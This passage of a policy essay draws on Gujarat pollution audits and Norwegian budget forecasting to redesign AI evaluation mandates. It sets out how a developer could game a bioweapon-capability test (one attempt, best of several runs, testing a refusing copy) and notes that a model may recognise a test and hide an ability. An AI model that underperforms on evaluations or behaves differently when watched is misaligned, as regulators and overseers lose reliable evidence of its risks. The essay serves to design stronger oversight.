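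Gujarat's regulator approved similar reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might weaken over time if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They say only that payment by someone other than the company should be explored urgently. That may be too cautious, because Gujarat's old system was gamed despite having licences and rotation. A levy on developers could pay for the audits, and a regulator could assign the evaluators. But only two or three organisations may be able to test for a specialised danger such as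 bioweapons, so a developer could guess the likely evaluators and try to win favour with all of them.

### Hidden and changing tests

A developer can't prepare for a test question it hasn't seen. Gujarat's repeat readings worked in the same way, because auditors knew that each reading had a 20 per cent chance of being repeated but not which ones the engineers would choose. Tentative evidence suggests that the surprise itself mattered, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately after engineers had recently checked one of their plants. Plants knew the dates of ordinary audits, however, and could run their filters that day, so an auditor could truthfully report a misleadingly low pollution reading.

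An AI evaluator can draw its tasks from a large private collection and retire them after use. Some of these tasks should be of the same kind as the public ones, because in the simulated AI market most of the change in results came from private tests measuring different skills.

Secrecy makes a mistaken result harder to challenge, as American banks have complained. It can also fail if the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer may be able to record the questions. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running the model on their own machines, but the developer then has to trust them with a copy of the model, which is very valuable.

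### Several measures in place of one pass mark

Saparning would score every use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. The system would have to reach the threshold on each one. Suppose the threshold is 70 and a system scores 90 on four measures and 40 on control. Its average is 80, but it fails, so a developer can't make up for weak controls by improving something easier. (The formula needs a correction. Saparning defines the risk score as the likelihood and severity of harm but approves systems whose scores are high, so the scale would have to run the other way.)

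More thresholds also mean more mistaken failures. If a sound system has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of five independent measures, it has only a 77 per cent chance of passing them all. Developers will ask to retake the tests, and unlimited retakes would let unsound systems through by luck.

A bonus based on average error can be gamed if errors in opposite directions cancel out. The Gujarat bonus formula took the difference between the auditor's reading and the engineers' for each pollutant and averaged these differences, so an auditor who reported one water pollutant too low and another equally too high would have looked perfectly accurate. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and averaging the sizes of the errors instead would have prevented it.

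### Publication

Publication lets outsiders check a result, as Britain now intends with its business cases, and it also puts pressure on regulators. Gujarat's manufacturers complained in court that the pollution board had never used their audits. In 2010 the court ordered the board to use the data, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016). Neighbouring Maharashtra has published star ratings of large plants since 2017, based on government tests. J-PAL reports early results suggesting that a public rating makes the regulator more likely to take formal action against a plant.

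Publishing full reports of some AI tests would be unwise, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a bioweapon could help someone build one. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

Developers who report only a summary of their tests can leave out bad results. To prevent this, a mandate can require them to register each test before running it and to publish the number of runs beside the final score. Readers can then discount a score that was the best of 27 runs.

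### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Forecasters have more reason to be accurate if someone will compare their forecasts with the results. *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, by Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, describes a research programme, funded by Norway's finance ministry, that follows large projects through the scheme. A P85 budget is easy to score because about 15% of projects, or 14 of 96, should exceed it. But neither Norway nor Sweden has a formal process for tracing the causes of overruns.

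Counting overruns alone rewards padding, since a forecaster can avoid them all by doubling every budget. A better score charges for errors in both directions:

- 0.85 × (cost − budget) if the project exceeds its budget
- 0.15 × (budget − cost) if it doesn't.

Raising the budget by £1m then adds £150,000 to the charge if the project comes in below budget and saves £850,000 if it goes over. These effects balance when the chance of an overrun is 15 per cent, so an honest P85 figure gives the lowest expected charge. Managers could still spend up to the budget to make the forecast look accurate, so someone other than the manager should make the forecast.

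An AI evaluator could similarly forecast whether outside researchers will get past a model's safeguards within 90 days of release. This would cost little and produce a track record fairly quickly. The developer might try to influence the outcome by restricting researchers' access or by classifying a successful attack as something else, so someone independent would have to judge whether the forecast was correct.

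### Penalties

In Gujarat, better information changed plants' behaviour only where a bad reading had consequences. Plants polluting at more than ten times the legal limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for plants less than 50 per cent above the limit. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

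Penalties for bad results also give companies a reason to hide them. Each year about 30 per cent of the plants failed to submit an audit, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that very dirty plants were less likely to submit one under the old system. A missing or false report should therefore carry a larger penalty than a report of bad results.

AI laws differ greatly in how well their penalties deter violations. If delaying a release would cost a developer $50m, California's maximum penalty of $1m per violation wouldn't deter it from breaking a rule once, even if it were certain to be caught. In the European Union, a developer with a turnover of $10bn could face a fine of $300m, which would be enough to deter it if the chance of detection were above one in six and the regulator imposed the full amount. Damage to the company's reputation would add to either penalty.

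Saparning proposes revoking licences, which is an even heavier penalty. But a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a system that hospitals depend on, and a developer that expects this has less to fear.

### One rule, before and after

Suppose lawmakers worry that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A simple rule might require the developer to test each model on a recognised set of biology tasks before release, and allow release if the model completes fewer than half.

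The developer wants a low score, so it benefits from testing badly. Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of completing each task per attempt. The developer allows one attempt, reports 30 per cent and passes. A user who can try five times would succeed on 83 per cent of the tasks.

The developer can also repeat the whole test and report the lowest score. If the model's true score is 53 per cent and chance moves each result with a standard deviation of 5 points, one test has a 27 per cent chance of coming out below 50. With five tests, the chance that the lowest score is below 50 rises to 80 per cent. The developer can also test a version that refuses dangerous questions, so that the score reflects refusals more than knowledge, or postpone the test by calling the first public release a "preview".

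| Part of the rule | Easy to game | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | Release | Any outside access, including previews, and any large gain in ability since the last tested version |
| Who runs it | The developer | An accredited evaluator whom the regulator assigns and pays from a levy |
| Which model | The developer's choice | The version for release, and a copy trained not to refuse |
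| Which tasks | A public set | Private tasks that change, with as many attempts as a determined user would make |
| What the result decides | Release or no release | Which safeguards the developer must use, with stricter ones if the result is unclear |
| Who checks the evaluator | Nobody | A second evaluator, who repeats a random 20 per cent of the tasks |
| What people learn | One score | A public summary with the number of runs, and full results for the regulator |
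| What the largest fines punish | Release after a bad score | Concealed tests and false statements |

Under the redesigned rule, the same model scores 83 per cent. The developer may still release it, but only with strong safeguards, such as checking the identity of users who ask for advanced biology help. A bad result now does the developer less harm, so there is less reason to hide it. If the evaluator falsifies 10 results out of 100, a second evaluator who repeats 20 of the tests has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one falsified result. But models don't give identical answers every time, so the regulator should look for a pattern of disagreement before accusing anyone.

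Measuring gains from the last tested version stops a developer from avoiding a test by splitting one large update into several small ones. The evaluator also needs a deadline, say 30 days from when it gets full access. If the period started earlier, the developer could delay access and then blame the evaluator for not finishing. The parties will still argue about what counts as a large gain, and lawyers will probably find other gaps.

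### Where the analogy breaks

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but there are only a few frontier developers. An evaluator that loses one of them as a client may lose much of its income, and the staff on both sides are likely to know each other. Having so few developers also means that a regulator builds up a record of forecasts slowly. If ten developers each release four models a year, the regulator gets 40 forecasts to score, which is just about enough to tell a 10 per cent failure rate from a 20 per cent one. Collecting 40 forecasts from a single developer would take ten years.

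A Norwegian road changes little between the consultants' examination and its opening, but AI models would change greatly over the same period. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, with automated monitoring between full audits. Saparning's certificates would also expire. Frequent renewal keeps the results current, but it gives developers more chances to learn the test and evaluators more reason to treat it as a formality.

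The lack of a record of outcomes is harder to fix. Norway can count overruns, and engineers can measure smoke, but a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of following each release will probably not occur in the first few hundred releases, even if nobody tests anything. Regulators can score forecasts of lesser failures, but a model that resists common attacks may still be dangerous in the hands of an expert.

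Finally, surprise visits work at a factory because the manager can change the smoke but the smoke can't react to being sampled. An AI model may itself recognise a test and behave differently, even if the evaluator keeps the date and the questions secret. The redesigned rule only partly solves this problem. An evaluator can train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. A jump may expose an ability the model had been hiding, but it may also mean that the training taught the model something new.

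### The case against heavier rules

Duflo and colleagues estimated that Gujarat's new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. Nobody can make even that rough an estimate for AI. For example, a test that costs $2m and delays a release at a cost of $20m would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an accident that would do $10bn of damage by more than 0.22 percentage points. Without a reliable estimate of that reduction, supporters and opponents can each choose a number that suits them.

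Requiring a licence for each use could be especially burdensome. Saparning's scheme requires a separate decision for every field and jurisdiction, so a general-purpose model with ten uses in five countries would need 50. A large company can pay for that more easily than a new one, so the rule might protect the largest developers from competition. Norway limits the burden by reviewing only large projects. An AI rule could likewise cover only the most capable models, but developers would then have a reason to stay just below the limit.

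Delaying an update can also do harm, because the update may fix a security flaw or make a model less likely to help with an attack. Users would have to keep the older version until the evaluator finished. A rule could let developers release such fixes immediately and have the evaluator test them afterwards. Developers would be tempted to describe other updates as fixes, but the later test would make this risky.

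Qualified evaluators are scarce. If a mandate suddenly requires hundreds of audits, new firms may meet the demand with checklists, and developers will be able to show a certificate that means very little. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and propose an accreditation scheme and a body to audit the auditors, but both would take time to set up. A mandate that begins with a few developers and a few well-understood tests would strain evaluators less, but it would leave some risks untested for longer.

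The strongest objection may be the effect on developers' voluntary testing. A safety team that looks for dangerous behaviour out of curiosity can find problems no regulator has thought of. If every bad result can delay a release or appear in a lawsuit, managers may tell the team to look less hard. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith. Extending that protection to a developer's own exploratory tests would preserve much of this work, but a developer could then label any embarrassing test as exploratory. That would be harder if developers had to choose the label before the test began and report serious dangers whatever the label.
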